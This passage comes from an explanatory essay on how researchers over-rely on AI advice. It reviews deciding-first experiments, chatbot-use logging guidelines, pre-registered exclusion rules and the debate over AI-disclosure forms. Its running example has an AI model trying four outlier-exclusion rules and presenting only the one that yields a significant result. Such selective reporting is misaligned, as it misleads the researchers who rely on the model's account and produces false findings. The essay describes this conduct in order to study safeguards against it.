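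Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%:

- Suggestion shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72
- Forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67

Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. Waiting 30 seconds may work about as well. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

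Later studies have tested more directly whether it helps to decide before seeing the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers that found what the title states. The paper suggests that early advice can influence how someone sees the problem by drawing attention to particular cues. This fits the outlier case well, because once the assistant had called the 14 samples outliers, M. Varga was deciding what to do about them rather than whether they were outliers.

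Deciding first also has a cost, which *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* makes it possible to estimate. Participants judged whether two faces matched, and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. The paper's percentages work out as follows for every 100 cases of each kind:

| What happened | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the AI, so saw no advice | 26 (both wrong) | 89 (both right) |
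| Person disagreed and kept their answer | 62 (right) | 4 (wrong) |
| Person disagreed and switched | 12 (now wrong) | 6 (now right) |

People mostly kept their correct answers, but they also kept about 40% of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. When the person and the AI made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to prompt the person to reconsider. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in other ways.

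*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar drawback in samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. After giving an initial answer, people in both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

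Some of the figures may overstate how much researchers who care about their work over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that did and didn't find over-reliance. Over-reliance was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real jobs, while several of the studies that found it used paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. The radiologists are a worrying exception, because they over-relied on AI despite being experts.

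For a proposal to drop data, deciding first is probably still worthwhile. If M. Varga rejects a justified exclusion, the study keeps 14 faulty measurements and may miss a real effect, but if Varga accepts an unjustified one, the team may publish an effect that doesn't exist. The balance could easily be different for other proposals, such as a bug fix that a quick test can confirm.

### Practices that act before the decision

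Guidelines for political work already combine deciding first with keeping a record. In June 2026, the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's advice for politicians, officials and others who use chatbots to inform decisions. They ask users to treat every output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make. Their central rule is "You must show how you challenged or accepted the chatbot's choices."

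For each piece of work, one named owner uses the chatbot and another person checks how it was used. The owner has to record what the chatbot contributed and where it influenced the work, what the owner accepted or doubted, and whether the owner considered other ways of framing the issue. The checker should clear the work only after seeing at least the prompts, the checks and what changed, and should otherwise send it back.

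In an invented example, Alex, an official, has to write a brief on traffic congestion. Before opening the chatbot, Alex lists the affected groups and their interests and sends the list to a manager, Morgan. Alex then marks everything added after using the chatbot. Morgan can compare the two versions and ask whether Alex or the chatbot was behind each change, which a transcript alone could not show. Morgan still concludes that the chatbot may have had too much influence on the first shortlist, and plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist.

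M. Varga could do the same in ten minutes by plotting the 412 samples and noting which look wrong, and why, before asking the assistant. If Varga's list had two samples and the assistant's had 14, the other 12 would need an explanation. Helming and Marsh report no trial of their guidelines, but the order of the steps matches the experiments better than most research templates do.

They also suggest repeating a request with one detail changed, such as the stated concern, to see whether the recommendation changes. Varga could do this before accepting anything by asking again without the first p-value.

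A stricter approach is to fix the choices before anyone, human or AI, can see how they affect the result. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, an agent checks statistical claims using two independent programs. It extracts the claims word for word, freezes the list, and then writes all the code for both programs before running either, so it can't adjust a setting after seeing a result. Where the plan leaves something open, the agent applies 14 published default rules that don't depend on the outcome, such as using two-sided tests with a threshold of 0.05. If an ambiguity could change the verdict, the agent runs both versions as separate claims.

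This system would make it hard for an assistant to try four exclusion rules and report only one. But agreement between the two programs shows that they carried out the plan's calculation correctly, not that the plan is right. The paper describes the statistical version but doesn't evaluate it.

### The outlier case, three ways

If the treatment does nothing, a single planned analysis has a 5% chance of a significant result. The assistant had five analyses to choose from, one with all the samples and one for each of four exclusion rules. The chance that at least one of them would be significant is between 5% and 23% (1 − 0.95^5), depending on how much the analyses overlap.

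| Arrangement | What happens to the exclusion | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Varga accepts it, and the team publishes p = 0.03 | Up to 23% |
| Log, with review before the team uses the 398 samples | A statistician may reject it | Up to 14%, if the statistician catches half of such cases |
| Exclusion rule fixed before the first test | It breaks the plan, so the main result is still p = 0.08 | 5% |

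A log alone doesn't change the published result, unless Varga is more careful because someone might read the log. The benefit comes after publication, when a critic who gets access can find the one-minute acceptance and the three rejected rules, and the team can correct the paper.

Review before the analysis could have caught the exclusion in time. A statistician who saw that only one of four rules gave a p-value below 0.05 would very likely have asked for the instrument log. But if the entry contained only "a standard outlier rule", the statistician might have approved it as quickly as Varga did. Giving the statistician the 14 values and the instrument log, but not the treatment groups or the p-values, would help because they couldn't favour the result either. The review would still miss any choice that nobody had written down.

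A rule fixed in advance protects the result even if nobody notices that the suggestion is odd. Suppose the team planned to drop a sample only if the instrument had logged a fault. The assistant's proposal doesn't meet that rule, so the team can report an analysis based on it only as additional and unplanned. Zhou and Yu's project, which halted after its pre-registered test failed, shows that a team can keep to such a plan when the result is unwelcome.

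The fixed rule would reject the exclusion even if the 14 samples were faulty in a way that the instrument didn't log, though the team could still make an open, dated amendment. If an assistant drafts the plan, the rule also moves the AI's influence to an earlier stage. An assistant that doesn't know the results can't choose a rule for the p-value it produces, but it can still leave out a better rule or narrow the question, and the team would then follow that choice. The plan therefore needs its own entry in the log, and someone should sketch it before asking the assistant.

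None of these arrangements replaces the others. Only the log covers choices nobody planned for, and research usually involves many of them.

### Whether transparency is the wrong aim

Some researchers object that focusing on records avoids the more basic question of whether they should use generative AI for the task at all. A Leiden Madtrics post makes this case against GAIDeT, a taxonomy for declaring which research tasks people have delegated to AI. GAIDeT has an online generator that turns a checklist into a standard statement, and its designers say it supports responsible use "without burdening researchers". The post replies that a declaration alone risks becoming an "as if ethics", because authors can tick the boxes without asking whether they should have delegated the task. It adds that the designers never explain what editors and reviewers should do with the information.

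According to the post, a standard form can also make every use look legitimate, since it has a box for each. The form doesn't make the models less opaque, and it doesn't cover environmental harm or data taken without consent. It also makes individuals responsible for systemic problems, such as shrinking budgets and pressure to publish in a second language.

In a comment under the post, a defender of GAIDeT replies that it is infrastructure, not an ethical manifesto. It makes AI use visible and auditable without judging whether anyone should use AI, and the commenter argues that ethical debates risk remaining purely theoretical without such records. This is a fair answer to the charge that the form ignores the climate. If no paper mentions that AI proposed exclusions, nobody can study how often it does so or argue about whether it should. The answer is weaker if a journal treats a completed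 form as sufficient. M. Varga's team could truthfully tick "data analysis", and an editor could reasonably take that as a sign that the team had been careful.

The AI Accountability Lab has built the objection into its rules. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes not using generative AI the default and requires researchers to justify using it. They should write down their main reasons and consider alternatives, including asking a colleague. The laboratory strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise insights, but is more open to using it for code when a researcher has set the design. Under these rules, M. Varga would have had to explain why a search for measurement errors needed a chatbot rather than the instrument log. This requirement is well timed because researchers have to give their reasons before the AI has suggested anything.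 But many researchers would find the default too strict, and some might hide their use.

A more practical worry is that filling in forms will replace thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become ceremonial, or can make people more attached to a mistaken first view. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the same danger among intelligence analysts. When an organisation judges people only on their process, they can end up treating it as a ritual and putting their effort into looking rigorous. Judging them only on results is also risky, because they learn to manipulate the results. Managers at the food company Heinz, for example, received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments.

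Tetlock and Mellers suggest that some accountability for results can keep a process honest. With the team's prior consent, a laboratory could test its reviewers by planting good and bad suggestions among the real ones, as it might test an AI auditor with planted errors. If the reviewers stop only 2 of 20 bad suggestions before the analysis, the forms are doing little to keep bad suggestions out, however well people have filled them in.

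Planted suggestions could also test whether the log affects decisions. Researchers could give 200 analysts the same dataset and the same tempting suggestion to exclude some of the data, and require a randomly chosen half to write a log entry before accepting any suggestion. If 60 of the 100 analysts without this requirement accepted the exclusion and only 40 of the 100 with it did, that would be good evidence that writing the entry changes decisions. If the numbers were about equal, the log would still help anyone investigating the study later, but the team would need another way to protect the result.
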